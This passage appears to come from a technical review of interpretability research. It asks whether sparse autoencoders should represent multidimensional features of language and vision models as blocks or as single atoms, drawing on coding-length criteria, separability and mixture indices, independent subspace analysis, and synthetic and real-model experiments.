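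A stable rank of 3 also does not show that a block contains a three-dimensional feature. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports that, in synthetic data, blocks of three directions had absorbed up to three separate one-dimensional features. If three such features are equally common and equally variable, their block can have a stable rank of 3 without containing a multidimensional feature. Giving blocks different sizes might prevent this merging, but Jerpelea and Ananthram could not get SAEs with mixed block sizes to train well, even with a penalty on block size.

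### Choosing groups by their coding length

Description length can also help to choose the partition. Ma, Derksen and colleagues (2006), in *Segmentation of Multivariate Mixed Data via Lossy Data Coding and Compression*, used it to divide data points into groups that each lie near their own subspace. For a group of N points in d dimensions and a permitted squared error of ε² per point, their coding length is

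½ · (N + d) · [log₂(1 + dσ₁²/ε²) + log₂(1 + dσ₂²/ε²) + …],

where σ₁², σ₂² and so on are the variances in the group's principal directions. Each term has the same form as the one that Fel and colleagues use for a coordinate, with δ = ε²/d. The N in the first bracket accounts for the points and the d for describing the group's directions. If the data are divided into groups, each point also needs a label that names its group.

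Their algorithm starts with every point in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger saves the most bits. It stops when no merger saves any. The user doesn't have to specify the number of groups or the dimension of each, but both depend on the permitted error ε. In simulations, the number of groups did not always fall as ε grew.

For points spread evenly around a unit circle in 768 dimensions, with ε = 0.05, the formula gives 17.2 bits per point for one group in the plane. Dividing the circle into 32 groups, each made up of two opposite arcs, gives 13.1 bits per point plus 5 for the label, or 18.1 in total. Describing the directions takes about 13,000 bits for one group and about 322,000 for 32 groups, so the plane has the shorter description on both counts. The difference per point arises because the Gaussian code uses bits for the position along each pair of arcs'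 line, even though the radius is fixed.

Ma and colleagues assign each point to exactly one group, whereas an activation is a sum of contributions from several features. Their method therefore can't find the blocks of a network's activations directly, but researchers could apply it to the contributions of a feature they have already isolated. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches by adding an L0 penalty to an objective based on coding rates.

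For sums of features, description length can correct the bias of block counts towards merging. Suppose two independent one-dimensional features each occur with probability 0.1, and each coefficient takes 7 bits. Separate blocks need, on average, 0.94 bits to encode which blocks are active and 1.40 bits for the coefficients, or 2.34 bits in total. A shared block needs only 0.70 bits to encode whether it is active, but 2.66 bits for the coefficients because both must be sent whenever either feature is present, which brings the total to 3.36 bits. Merging shortens the description only when each feature accompanies the other in more than about 72% of its occurrences, whereas any overlap is enough for merging to lower the block count.

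The advantage is larger for two independent circles with the same frequencies. The correct partition takes 3.7 bits per activation. The wrong partition, which pairs one direction from each circle, takes 6.7 bits, because both blocks have to send all their coordinates whenever either circle is present.

These figures assume that a zero coordinate takes as many bits as any other. A code that uses fewer bits for zeros would reduce the penalties for merging and for using the wrong partition, and an ideal joint code would remove both. The number of bits a block needs therefore depends on how its coordinates are distributed when it is active, including how often only some of them are zero.

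## What the distribution of coefficients reveals about block size and partition

We can also examine the distribution of a block's coordinates without converting it into bits. If two coordinates vary independently, or are never non-zero together, separate atoms can describe them without hiding any relation between them. If the coordinates depend on each other whichever axes we choose, a block is the more natural unit.

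### When a feature breaks up

Engels and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. They consider only the inputs on which a feature is active, and look at how its contributions are distributed within its subspace. The feature is reducible if some rotation of the axes and shift of the origin divides its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
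- **Mixture:** b is zero on some share w of the inputs, and the distribution of the other inputs does not overlap with that part.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. The paper gives the latitude and longitude of a place as an example of a separable feature, and the breed of a dog, with one direction per breed, as an example of a mixture. Whether latitude and longitude are separable depends on the data. They are independent for points scattered evenly over a rectangular map, but not for real cities, which cluster on land.

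The mixture condition is needed partly because the definition leaves out inputs on which the feature is inactive. Suppose two independent one-dimensional features, a and b, each occur on 10% of inputs. Among the inputs that contain at least one of them, they are dependent, because if one is absent, the other must be present. They still count as a mixture because b is zero on 47% of these inputs.

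Engels and colleagues also describe the mixture condition in words, saying that a and b are never active at the same time. This description is stricter than their formula and would exclude the two independent features, which occur together on 5% of the inputs that contain either. The difference between the two matters most for features with a few fixed values, such as weekdays.

### The two indices

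Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to meeting them. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information is the average number of bits learned about one variable by observing another, and it is zero if they are independent. A low index therefore suggests that the feature can be split into independent parts.

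The ε-mixture index is the largest share of the feature's values f that fit into one thin band:

|v · f + c| < ε · √(mean of (v · f + c)²),

where v is any direction and c any offset. A high index means that one coordinate is nearly constant on many inputs, as it would be in a mixture.

A single angle describes the rotation of a feature in a plane. Engels and colleagues centre the points, rescale them to a mean squared length of 2, and try 1,000 angles. At each angle they count the points in each cell of a 40-by-40 grid and calculate the mutual information from the counts. To find the best band, they use 10,000 steps of gradient descent with ε = 0.1, replacing the band's sharp edges with smooth ones that sharpen during the search.

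### Four distributions in a plane

We can calculate both indices for simple distributions. In the table, the coefficients on the independent axes are spread evenly over a square. The axes that are never active together are each active half the time, with coefficients spread evenly between −1 and 1. The seven points are equally likely and form a regular heptagon.

| Distribution | Separability index | Mixture index | Better description |
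|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform circle | infinite (about 2.5 bits on the grid) | 22% | One block |
| Two independent axes | 0 bits | 11% | Two atoms |
| Two axes never active together | 1 bit | 52% | Two atoms |
| Seven fixed points | 1.95 bits | 29% | Seven atoms or one block |

The atoms on the two axes have signed coefficients here, so a standard SAE would need four.

On the circle, knowing one coordinate exactly leaves only two possible values for the other, whichever axes we use. Because the coordinates are continuous, their mutual information is infinite until we round them to a grid. Halving the width of the grid cells would add about one bit. The mixture index is well above zero even for a perfect circle, because a band along its edge contains a long arc.

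For the independent axes, two atoms use as many coefficients as a block, but each coefficient has a meaning that doesn't depend on the other. The axes that are never active together show why both indices are necessary. Their coordinates are dependent, since one must be zero whenever the other is non-zero, so the separability index alone would favour a block. But two atoms are clearly better, because only one is active at a time.

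The result for the circle assumes a fixed radius r. If the angle is still uniform but r² follows an exponential distribution, the points have a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, and any two perpendicular coordinates are independent. The feature is then reducible, although its angle may mean exactly what it did before. This could matter in practice, since Engels and colleagues found that the radius of their GPT-2 circles varied with an "intensity" direction, which made the structure more like a cone. Dividing every point by its length would restore the circle, but it would also turn two independent Gaussian features of equal variance into a circle.

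### Seven points or a circle

Weekdays are a hard case because the two versions of the mixture condition classify them differently. Any line through two corners of a heptagon contains two of the seven points and misses the other five, so the formula classifies the heptagon as a mixture, as it would any finite set of points in a plane. The verbal version does not, because no choice of perpendicular axes places all seven points on the axes.

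The heptagon cannot be separable either. If a and b were independent and took m and n values respectively, all m · n combinations would occur. Seven is prime, so either a or b would have to be constant, and the points would lie on a line. This argument depends on the number of values, not their meaning. If a network placed four equally common seasons at the corners of a square, their coordinates would be independent, and the definition would split the seasons into two binary features.

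The mixture index doesn't settle the question. The index is 29% for seven evenly spaced points, 25% for twelve, and 22% for the continuous circle. Engels and colleagues judged a synthetic distribution with an index of 17.8% unlikely to be a mixture, and another with an index of 25.9% likely to be one. By that standard, the seven points would count as a mixture, but the circle falls between the two values.

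The mixture index distinguishes a heptagon from seven unrelated categories. If each day of the week had its own perpendicular direction, the seven points would form a simplex, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a triangle. Six of the seven points would lie in one flat slice, giving a mixture index of at least 86%. A heptagon in a plane therefore suggests that the network represents a relation between the days, even if it only uses seven points.

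In Mistral 7B, a language model, the activations for plain weekdays cluster at the corners of the heptagon. To look for values between the corners, Engels and colleagues gave the model phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late versions closer to the next, much as Olah had suggested for midnight on Tuesday.

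This is evidence that the positions between the weekdays have a meaning, but seven atoms could produce it too. If the atoms for Sunday and Monday were both partly active, their sum would lie between the two days. The midpoint of the straight line between neighbouring days is still 90% of the radius from the centre, so it would be hard to tell from a point on the circle in a scatter plot. Seven atoms with one active at a time are sparser for ordinary text that only names days, but the block is the simpler description if intermediate values are common.

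### Independence between blocks

With several features, independence can also indicate which directions belong in the same block. Independent subspace analysis (ISA) searches for a linear change of coordinates in which the new coordinates form independent groups. It generalizes independent component analysis (ICA), in which every group has one coordinate.

*Towards a general independent subspace analysis* describes Hyvärinen and Hoyer's 2000 model as a special case that uses groups of equal size and assumes a particular form of dependence within each group. Theis dropped both assumptions and required only that each group be irreducible, meaning that no invertible linear change of coordinates splits off an independent part. Irreducibility resembles the separability condition of Engels and colleagues, but their condition allows only rotations and shifts. A group made of two independent features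 whose directions are 60 degrees apart is therefore reducible under Theis's definition, but no rotation makes its coordinates independent unless both features are Gaussian.

According to Theis's theorem, the division into independent, irreducible groups is unique if the data have a finite covariance and no independent part is Gaussian. The order of the groups and the choice of axes inside each one remain free, as they do for blocks. Gutch and Theis (2007), in *Independent Subspace Analysis Is Unique, Given Irreducibility*, sketched a proof that allows groups of any size. Their later paper, *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (2012), points out that the dimensions of the groups are therefore unique too, so under these conditions the data determine the block sizes as well as the partition.

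For example, suppose the two circles in the planes of u₁, v₁ and u₂, v₂ always occur together but have independent angles. Counting active blocks can't reveal the right partition, but testing which coordinates are independent can. The squared coordinates along u₁ and v₁ add up to a constant, so their correlation is −1, while the squared coordinates along u₁ and u₂ have a correlation of zero. The coordinates have to be squared first because the unsquared ones are all uncorrelated.

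Gaussian features are an exception because rotating two independent Gaussian coordinates of equal variance gives another independent pair. Theis showed that the Gaussian part as a whole is still unique, but the directions within it are not. If the strengths of both circles varied so that the circles became Gaussian with the same variance, the correct and wrong pairings would fit equally well.

One practical way to find the groups is to run ICA and then group the components that remain dependent. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* (2006) proves that this works for certain distributions, including those with elliptical symmetry and two-dimensional ones that are unchanged by a 90-degree rotation. Uniform circles meet both conditions, and twelve evenly spaced months meet the second. Seven weekdays meet neither, but the method may still work for them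 because the conditions are sufficient, not necessary. *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the ‘Curse of Dimensionality’* (Szabó and Lőrincz, 2007) uses the theorem to estimate groups without knowing their dimensions in advance.

These results don't apply directly to a network in superposition. Theis's theorem recovers the groups through an invertible matrix, so their dimensions can't add up to more than d, but the GPT-2 block SAE of Dalili and Mahdavi has 24,576 directions in a 768-dimensional space. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a unique partition of the whole activation space, though we can still use ISA within a small candidate subspace.

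### What atomic features add

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* takes the opposite approach and predicts that real one-dimensional features persist as SAEs grow. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 atoms had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE.

Matching atoms to those of a larger SAE at a cosine threshold of 0.7 is not a usable test for blocks. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 45.6 degrees, and with four evenly spaced rays in a plane, every direction is within 45 degrees of a ray. An atom in the plane of a circle can therefore have a match in the larger SAE even if both SAEs are only tiling the circle.

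Peng and colleagues also matched features by the correlation of their coefficients, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 60% of features in one model and 66% in the other persisted. This matching can detect some tiling. For a rare circle and exact codes that use only the two nearest rays, an atom from a set of four has a correlation of 0.83 with the aligned atom in a set of eight, but only 0.50 with the aligned atom in a set of 24. But a failed match would not show that the feature is a circle, because splitting a category into subcategories also changes when atoms are active. Checking whether a plane persists while its atoms change would be more informative, but the matching compares only individual atoms.

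Peng and colleagues also argue that circles and other curved structures are compatible with atomic features. They took twelve month-related atoms from an SAE with 131,072 atoms and recorded their coefficients on the 366 possible dates. The coefficients reproduced the geometric structure of the dates without any information about the atoms' directions. But atoms that tile a circle would do the same. They chose the twelve atoms by exploratory inspection and give no rule for when such a group should count as one block.

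### From definitions to real activations

The estimates are unreliable with few samples. The true mutual information for the evenly filled square is zero, but if we draw 1,000 points from it, the 40-by-40 grid gives about 0.4 bits because chance leaves some cells empty and others crowded. With 10,000 points the error falls to about 0.04 bits. Engels and colleagues treated two synthetic distributions with indices below 0.5 bits as probably separable, and the error from a small sample can be nearly that large. In three dimensions, a grid with 40 divisions per axis has 64,000 cells.

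Engels and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring only planes. For each of 1,000 clusters of SAE atoms in GPT-2, they projected the reconstructed contributions onto up to four planes, each spanned by two consecutive principal components, and averaged the results. They then ranked the clusters by the product of the separability index and one minus the mixture index. The weekday cluster came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. When the two indices were combined differently, the months fell to 105th. The indices can therefore help find candidates but provide no natural threshold. Engels and colleagues could not tell whether the other high-ranking clusters were multidimensional features that they had failed to interpret.

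ISA also needs a threshold in practice. Theis notes that estimation errors would always put everything into a single group if the method required exact independence. In one test, Theis generated 100 noisy matrices with ten hidden blocks of one to six dimensions each, and a threshold of 0.1 recovered all the block sizes. Theis calls choosing the threshold non-trivial, and a language model has no known block sizes to calibrate it against.

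Dependence between real features makes the threshold harder to choose. If the two circles above had independent angles but became stronger and weaker together, an exact test of independence would merge them into one four-dimensional block. The result can also depend on which inputs are used. Two features that each occur on 10% of inputs and never occur together share only 0.016 bits of information about each other's presence over all inputs, but a full bit over the inputs that contain one of them. The same threshold could therefore separate them on the first set of inputs and merge them on the second.

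All these tests need a candidate subspace. Engels and colleagues formed theirs by clustering atoms with similar directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that similar directions are not always enough to find a manifold. They instead record which atoms are active on each input and fit an Ising model, a physics model that assigns a coupling to each pair of atoms. Atoms with a positive coupling tend to be active together, as in capture, and atoms with a negative coupling tend to exclude each other, as in shattering. Groups of strongly coupled atoms become candidates for blocks. Negative couplings are ambiguous, however, because atoms for seven unrelated categories exclude each other just as atoms that tile a circle do.

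The SAE can also distort the distribution that the indices measure. If it uses only one atom at a time for a circle, its reconstructions lie on separate rays even where the network's own values are continuous. The original activations avoid this distortion but also contain every other feature. Projecting them onto the candidate plane removes only the components perpendicular to it, so features that overlap the plane can still blur the circle or add their own dependence.

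## Experiments on synthetic data with known subspaces

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so a researcher who finds many narrow atoms can't easily tell whether they together represent one subspace. With synthetic data, researchers choose the subspaces, build each artificial activation by adding points from a few of them, and compare what a dictionary recovers with what they put in. These tests can also help determine whether a bad result occurs because the loss is lower for the wrong description, because the encoder can't compute the right one, or because gradient descent fails to find it.

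### One feature of fixed or varying strength

Michaud and colleagues used the simplest data, a single feature whose values lay on a circle or a higher-dimensional hollow sphere of radius 1. They trained standard SAEs for 12,000 steps on batches of 2,048 points, and the loss was the squared error plus 0.1 times the L1 penalty. On the circle, the loss fell slightly as the SAE grew and levelled off only after dozens of latents. On the higher-dimensional spheres, it was still falling at 10,000 latents.

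When they repeated the experiment with points between 0.5 and 2 units from the origin, the early plateau at about 2k latents (four in a plane) appeared. They think the latents probably form a signed basis, with one latent for each of k directions and one for its opposite.

The plateau also appeared with JumpReLU SAEs, whose latents output zero below a threshold and leave larger values unchanged. The penalty on these SAEs was based on the hyperbolic tangent of each coefficient, which is almost linear for coefficients up to 2 at the scale Michaud and colleagues chose. The penalty was therefore close to the L1 penalty of the first experiment, and the main difference was the activation function.

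### Why the loss levels off

Michaud and colleagues do not explain why training stops at a signed basis. The earlier explanation, that a one-layer encoder can't produce the codes that have a lower penalty, is an inference, but we can calculate whether it predicts a plateau in the right place.

Suppose the feature's directions are evenly spread over its k-dimensional subspace, and latent i computes ReLU(wᵢ · x) without a threshold and multiplies the unit atom aᵢ. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, subtracting the reconstruction of −x from the reconstruction of x leaves

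(w₁ · x)a₁ + (w₂ · x)a₂ + (w₃ · x)a₃ + …

If both reconstructions are exact, this sum equals 2x for every x in the subspace. Taking the trace of both sides gives w₁ · a₁ + w₂ · a₂ + … = 2k. The atoms have length 1, so the lengths of the w's must add up to at least 2k. The average coefficient of each latent is proportional to the length of its w, so the mean L1 is lowest when these lengths add up to exactly 2k, as they do for the signed basis. In a plane, the lowest mean L1 is 4/π (about 1.27) times the average radius for any SAE with four or more latents. Allowing some error in exchange for smaller coefficients doesn't change the conclusion.

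Extra latents can therefore help only if they have thresholds, but a high threshold suits only one input strength, because a stronger input activates the latent over a wider arc. In the earlier example, 24 latents are each active within 15 degrees at radius 1. If the weights give the reconstruction the right average length at radius 1, the reconstruction at radius 2 is more than 50 times too long.

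Lower thresholds avoid this problem but save very little. The table gives the average loss for a feature in a plane, with the same penalty as in the experiment. In the right-hand column, the radius is evenly distributed between 0.5 and 2. The middle row assumes the latents are evenly spaced and share the best single threshold.

| Dictionary and codes | Radius fixed at 1 | Radius from 0.5 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
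| Four latents, optimal codes | 0.1224 | 0.1542 |
| Unlimited latents, one-layer encoder | 0.0975 | 0.1523 |
| Unlimited latents, optimal codes | 0.0975 | 0.1225 |

With optimal codes, extra latents lower the loss by about a fifth, whether the radius is fixed or varies. A one-layer encoder can achieve this reduction when the radius is fixed, but only about a 1% reduction when it varies. In the varying case, a plot of the loss would appear to plateau at four latents. Giving the latents different thresholds might lower the loss slightly more.

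The JumpReLU result fits this explanation because a JumpReLU latent also has a fixed threshold and an arc that widens as the input grows stronger. But gradient descent could have missed better solutions in both experiments. A direct test would replace the encoder with codes optimized separately for each input. If the encoder causes the plateau, the loss should then keep falling beyond 2k latents.

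### Forty-eight features in 128 dimensions

Bhalla and colleagues tested SAEs on data with several features at once. They built 48 features, six versions each of eight shapes: line segments, circles, flat disks, spheres, tori, helices, Möbius strips and Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets). They centred each feature on the origin, gave all of them the same average size, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each of the two million training points was the sum of four features, with almost no noise. The SAEs had 512 atoms and used TopK, with nine values of s between 3 and 25.

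To score a feature of span dimension k, they chose the k atoms whose directions best covered its true contributions, set all other coefficients to zero, and measured how much of the feature's variance the SAE still reconstructed. The score peaked near s = 4. They attribute this peak to features shattering when s is lower and being diluted when it is higher.

Only one of the nine settings, s = 3, lies below the peak, so there is little evidence that the score declines on that side. Even at the peak, the SAE can't reconstruct every feature exactly. The eight shapes span 21 dimensions in total, or 2.6 each on average, so reconstructing four features exactly takes about ten coefficients. With s = 4, each feature gets one active atom on average, which is the setting in which Dalili and Mahdavi's covering theorem requires the most tiling. Although s = 4 scored best among the settings tested, this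 doesn't show that the SAE captured the features well.

The score can also be low for a dictionary that captures a feature perfectly. Suppose an SAE represents a circle with the atoms u, −u, v and −v. The scoring procedure selects two atoms for a circle, and here it will take one from each opposite pair, such as u and v. The largest of 512 activations are practically always positive, so these two atoms cover only one side of each axis and reconstruct 50% of the variance. Allowing extra atoms, as Bhalla and colleagues did in a second comparison, may not help, because the procedure selects atoms that add new directions, and −u and −v add none to u and v.

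Another of their measurements favours a larger s. The Ising couplings between atoms separated the features most clearly when s was between about 8 and 16. Four features need about ten coefficients on average, which falls within that range.

Dilution at high s is not necessary for low loss. The dimensions of the 48 features add up to 6 · 21 = 126, which is less than 128, so their random subspaces are almost certainly linearly independent. A linear encoder can then recover each feature's coordinates without interference from the others. An SAE with a signed basis for every feature would need only 252 of its 512 atoms. No four features span more than 16 dimensions, so this SAE would have practically no error at s = 16, 20 or 25.

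Other dictionaries could have equally low error, since TopK has no penalty favouring the smallest group of atoms. Gradient descent may also have trouble finding the signed basis. With 126 random directions in 128 dimensions, each direction lies close to the span of the others, so an encoder that cancels all the interference needs weight vectors about 6.5 times as long as the atoms. The diluted SAEs may therefore have reached a different, equally good solution or stopped short of the minimum.

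### Blocks compared with single atoms

Fel and colleagues put 128 features, half of them line segments and half curved shapes, into a 128-dimensional space. The features' dimensions add up to about 237, so no linear encoder can separate all of them. Each of the 300,000 training points contained four features and no noise.

The experiments matched each feature to the block whose activity best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the feature's variance that block reconstructed. For the TopK SAE, they used the k best-fitting atoms instead of one block. Each method was run with several settings, and the best result was reported. The comparison included two recent methods that also use multidimensional units: SMixAE, which divides an SAE into small groups called experts, and MFA, a mixture of factor analyzers. An oracle given the true subspaces for each input provided an upper limit.

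| Method | Variance recovered | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Three types of block SAE | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| TopK SAE | about 0.53 | |
| SMixAE | about 0.71 | about 0.85 |
| MFA | about 0.38 | about 0.88 |
| Oracle | about 0.99 | |

The block SAEs did much better than the TopK SAE, but multidimensional features can't account for the whole gap. The TopK SAE's score of 0.53 is an average over all the features, so if it had recovered the line segments perfectly, its average on the curved shapes would be only 0.06. It probably did poorly on many of the segments as well, even though its coefficients could be negative and a single atom could therefore have represented a whole segment.

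Interference from other active features may explain most of the variance that the best block SAEs did not recover. If a block of three directions uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, each of the other three active features adds, on average, 3/128 of its squared length to the block's coordinates. Together they add an error of about 7%, so even a block in the right subspace would recover only about 93% of the variance. A separately trained encoder can reduce this error by using directions that overlap less with the other features.

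Fel and colleagues repaired the two rival methods. In SMixAE, they removed the LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative values, and kept the strongest experts for each input separately instead of choosing them across a whole batch. They report only the combined gain, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

MFA assumes that each activation comes from a single component. With four features present out of 128, there are 10.7 million possible combinations, too many for each to have its own component. When several components could have produced an activation, MFA averages them, but averaging points from different subspaces does not give their sum. Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces MFA had learned, chose the best-fitting few for each activation, and fitted all their coordinates together, sometimes followed by brief further training. The large improvement suggests that MFA had found useful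 subspaces but combined them wrongly. Fel and colleagues call the repair a heuristic because it abandons MFA's assumption about how the data arise.

### An independent test

Jerpelea and Ananthram, who were not in the group that introduced these block SAEs, tested the main type on nearly the same data. Their SAE had 256 blocks of three directions, with four blocks active. This setting should have been easy because it had two blocks for every feature, as many active blocks as active features, and enough directions per block for the largest feature. They also made a second dataset in which some features tended to occur together. The ordinary SAE had the same number of parameters and active coefficients as the block SAE.

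| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary SAE, atoms grouped after training | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| Block SAE | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The scores again give the average share of variance recovered. The difference between 0.77 and 0.36 probably exaggerates the advantage of blocks. A single atom with non-negative coefficients can recover at most half the variance of a centred line segment and a quarter of the variance of a circle. The highest possible average for one atom per feature on a mixture like this is therefore about 0.37, so an SAE could score 0.36 even if it had learned a suitable set of atoms for every feature. The scores for grouped atoms are a fairer comparison. Blocks still score higher than grouped atoms, and the difference grows when features are correlated, because grouping methods can mistake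 features that often occur together for one feature.

The block SAE's score of 0.77 is well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues reported. Their figures come from the best settings in a search, while Jerpelea and Ananthram used one standard setting. Interference alone would lower the score only to about 0.93 for blocks of three directions, so something else must have lowered it further. The most likely cause is that some features split between blocks.

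### How blocks split

Jerpelea and Ananthram trained the block SAE from ten random starting points and counted how many blocks it took to recover more than 80% of each feature's variance. It took one block, two blocks, or more than eight, and they counted more than eight as a failure. A single block nearly always recovered the segments, spheres, helices and tori. Results for the other shapes varied from run to run, but for every feature, a single block was enough in at least one run. Blocks from different runs matched closely, except where features had split.

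Features still split when the SAE had 128 blocks, one for each feature, so an excess of blocks was not the cause. In that case, a feature that takes two blocks leaves at least one other feature without a block of its own. Raising the number of active blocks made the splitting worse. With eight active blocks for four features, every feature split. We would expect this from the loss, because each feature can then use a second block without penalty, and the second block can reduce the error that interference leaves.

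With four active blocks, however, the loss should favour one block per feature. Suppose one block covers the horizontal axis of a circle and another covers the vertical axis. If only one is active at a time, choosing the better one for each point still leaves an average of 18% of the circle's variance unexplained. If both are active, they use two of the four active blocks, which may leave none for another feature. One block covering the whole plane would avoid both problems, so gradient descent seems to stop short of the best solution.

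Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 split pairs through training to see how this happens. The two blocks in a pair began to specialize in the same feature at around the third epoch, or pass through the data. Their subspaces overlapped more at first, then moved apart until they were nearly perpendicular. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that both blocks first learn the feature's strongest directions, and that each then receives updates only from the inputs on which it is active, which reinforces their differences. They say they don't fully understand the result, because blocks that represent perpendicular parts of one feature would work best if they were active together, and these seldom are.

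The split is also surprising because it should be unstable for an isolated circle. Each block has spare directions, and turning one of them slightly towards the missing axis would lower the error. In the full dataset, those spare directions may hold parts of other features, which could keep the split in place. Training the same block SAE on a single circle would be a simple test of this conjecture.

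### Tournament Top-K

Jerpelea and Ananthram used the history of the split pairs to design a different selection rule, Tournament Top-K. For each input, the rule goes through the blocks from strongest to weakest. If a block's subspace overlaps with that of a stronger block already selected, the rule skips the weaker block and records a win for the stronger one. It continues until it has selected s blocks.

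The rule skips a block when a measure of overlap exceeds 0.1. Many pairs pass this level early in training but later settle on different features, so the comparisons start only after about 16 epochs, and losing one comparison is not final. If two blocks share a feature, each wins some of the comparisons. They can no longer divide the feature between them, so each has to learn all of it, and their overlap grows. Once the overlap passes 0.5, the rule permanently assigns the feature to the block with more wins.

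On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%, and the average variance also rose. The 77% is a share of features, not the average variance of 0.77 in the table above.

The improvement shows that training can reach better solutions than it does with ordinary block TopK. The new rule helps gradient descent, but it also forbids some combinations of blocks that ordinary TopK allows. In the synthetic data, features occupy random subspaces, so two features rarely overlap much. If a network stores related features in overlapping subspaces, the rule could suppress one of them whenever both are present. The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 might then need to change, and they would have to be chosen without known features to guide the choice.

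### Blocks of different sizes

Half the features in this dataset need only one direction, but every block has three. Jerpelea and Ananthram therefore tried an SAE with 128 blocks of one direction, 38 of two and 90 of three. They hoped each feature would be learned by a block of the same size.

With ordinary block TopK, larger blocks tended to have longer coordinate vectors, so they made up most of the selected blocks. Line segments ended up in three-dimensional blocks, and the SAE recovered the curved features poorly. Dividing each vector's length by the square root of its block's size favored one-dimensional blocks too much, and subtracting a penalty proportional to block size failed in a similar way. Replacing TopK with a JumpReLU and an L0 penalty didn't work either.

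They calculated that the mixed SAE would have a lower loss than the ordinary block SAE if every feature were in a block of the correct size, but training doesn't find this arrangement. Their explanation is that a feature becomes tied to a block within the first few epochs, and moving it to another block would raise the loss for a long time before lowering it. Gradient descent doesn't make such moves.

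Choosing block sizes by comparing trained SAEs is therefore risky. Equal blocks can outperform mixed ones because they are easier to train, even when the data contain features of several sizes and a mixed dictionary would describe them better.

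## Whether feature splitting in trained networks hides subspaces

Researchers don't know the true subspaces of a trained network, but they can choose a concept with a known range, such as the years of a century, and see which values activate each atom. Many atoms that each activate on only a few values could mean that an SAE is tiling a subspace, but they could also come from a hierarchy of concepts, a frequent combination of concepts or a plain list of values.

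### Continuous concepts in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues put temperatures, ages, colours, years and other values into sentence templates and recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19. They also trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens of general text: L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest coefficients across a whole batch, so some inputs keep more coefficients than others. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. The dictionaries had 8 or 16 times as many atoms as an activation has entries, and the L0 was 64, 128 or 256.

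For each concept, Bhalla and colleagues picked atoms one at a time, each time taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. Averaged over concepts and SAEs, the explained variance kept rising well past k atoms, where k is the dimension of the concept's span, before levelling off. They concluded that the SAEs dilute these concepts across a large and partly redundant set of atoms.

A k-dimensional feature can take more than k atoms without being diluted, because a signed basis already takes 2k. In a synthetic test, Dalili and Mahdavi trained TopK SAEs on sums of four features drawn from 256 known ones, and counted the atoms that made up 90% of each feature's reconstruction. With an L0 of 64, features of 1, 4, 8 and 16 dimensions took 2.0, 8.1, 17.9 and 31.8 atoms, close to 2k. With an L0 of 32, the 16-dimensional features took 647 atoms and the SAE explained only 47% of their variance,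 while the smaller features still took about 2k atoms. So 2k is a better baseline than k for the Llama SAEs. Even a plateau beyond 2k could have a cause other than dilution, since "Tuesday" and "Thursday" differ in spelling as well as in their place in the week, and atoms for such differences would also raise the curve.

The activity of individual atoms is more direct evidence. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the ten strongest atoms for years in each SAE and found smooth, overlapping profiles, each covering a limited part of the range. Adding atoms to the reconstruction filled in the curve patch by patch. Most SAEs also had atoms for the decade and atoms for the last digit of the year, which were active once every ten years.

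Each last-digit atom is active on years a decade apart, such as 1903, 1913 and 1923, rather than on consecutive years, which suggests that the last digit is a separate feature. If all 100 years are equally common, the last digit and the decade are statistically independent. Ten atoms for digits and ten for decades can identify every year with two active atoms. If the two features occupy perpendicular subspaces, the definition of Engels and colleagues would split them, and a single block for "year" would hide their separation.

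For weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points from the three-dimensional space in which the activations varied most, and coloured each point by its strongest atom. The atoms divided the space into regions for the different days, by angle in TopK SAEs and along straight lines in L1 SAEs. These maps show that the atoms are selective, but they can't show that the network uses the values between the days, because seven atoms for seven separate categories would also produce seven regions.

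### Curve orientations in InceptionV1

InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, represents a continuous concept, the orientation of curves. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in its early layers that each respond to curves within a limited range of orientations. Liv Gorton later found SAE atoms that also respond to limited ranges and fill most of the gaps between the neurons' ranges. Fel and colleagues trained a block SAE on the same network and found one block of 16 directions that was active at every orientation.

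They then rotated a synthetic curve through a full turn and recorded the block's contribution at each angle. The contributions formed a closed path, which they decomposed into Fourier modes. As the curve turns once, the first mode goes around a circle once, the second twice and the third three times. These three modes held 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, and each later mode held much less. The second mode is the same for a curve and its 180-degree rotation, which could explain why some curve neurons respond to both.

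Each mode has its own plane, so the first three span six dimensions, although one angle is enough to describe the orientation. A two-dimensional block could capture at most 59% of the variance.

Any closed path can be written as a sum of Fourier modes, so Fel and colleagues compared the result with a random baseline and found it far from random. But separate detectors can produce a similar spectrum. Suppose eight perpendicular directions, which would fit in a block of 16, are each active at constant strength over their own 90-degree wedge. Their first three modes account for 54%, 27% and 6% of the variance, or 87% in total, compared with 89% for the block.

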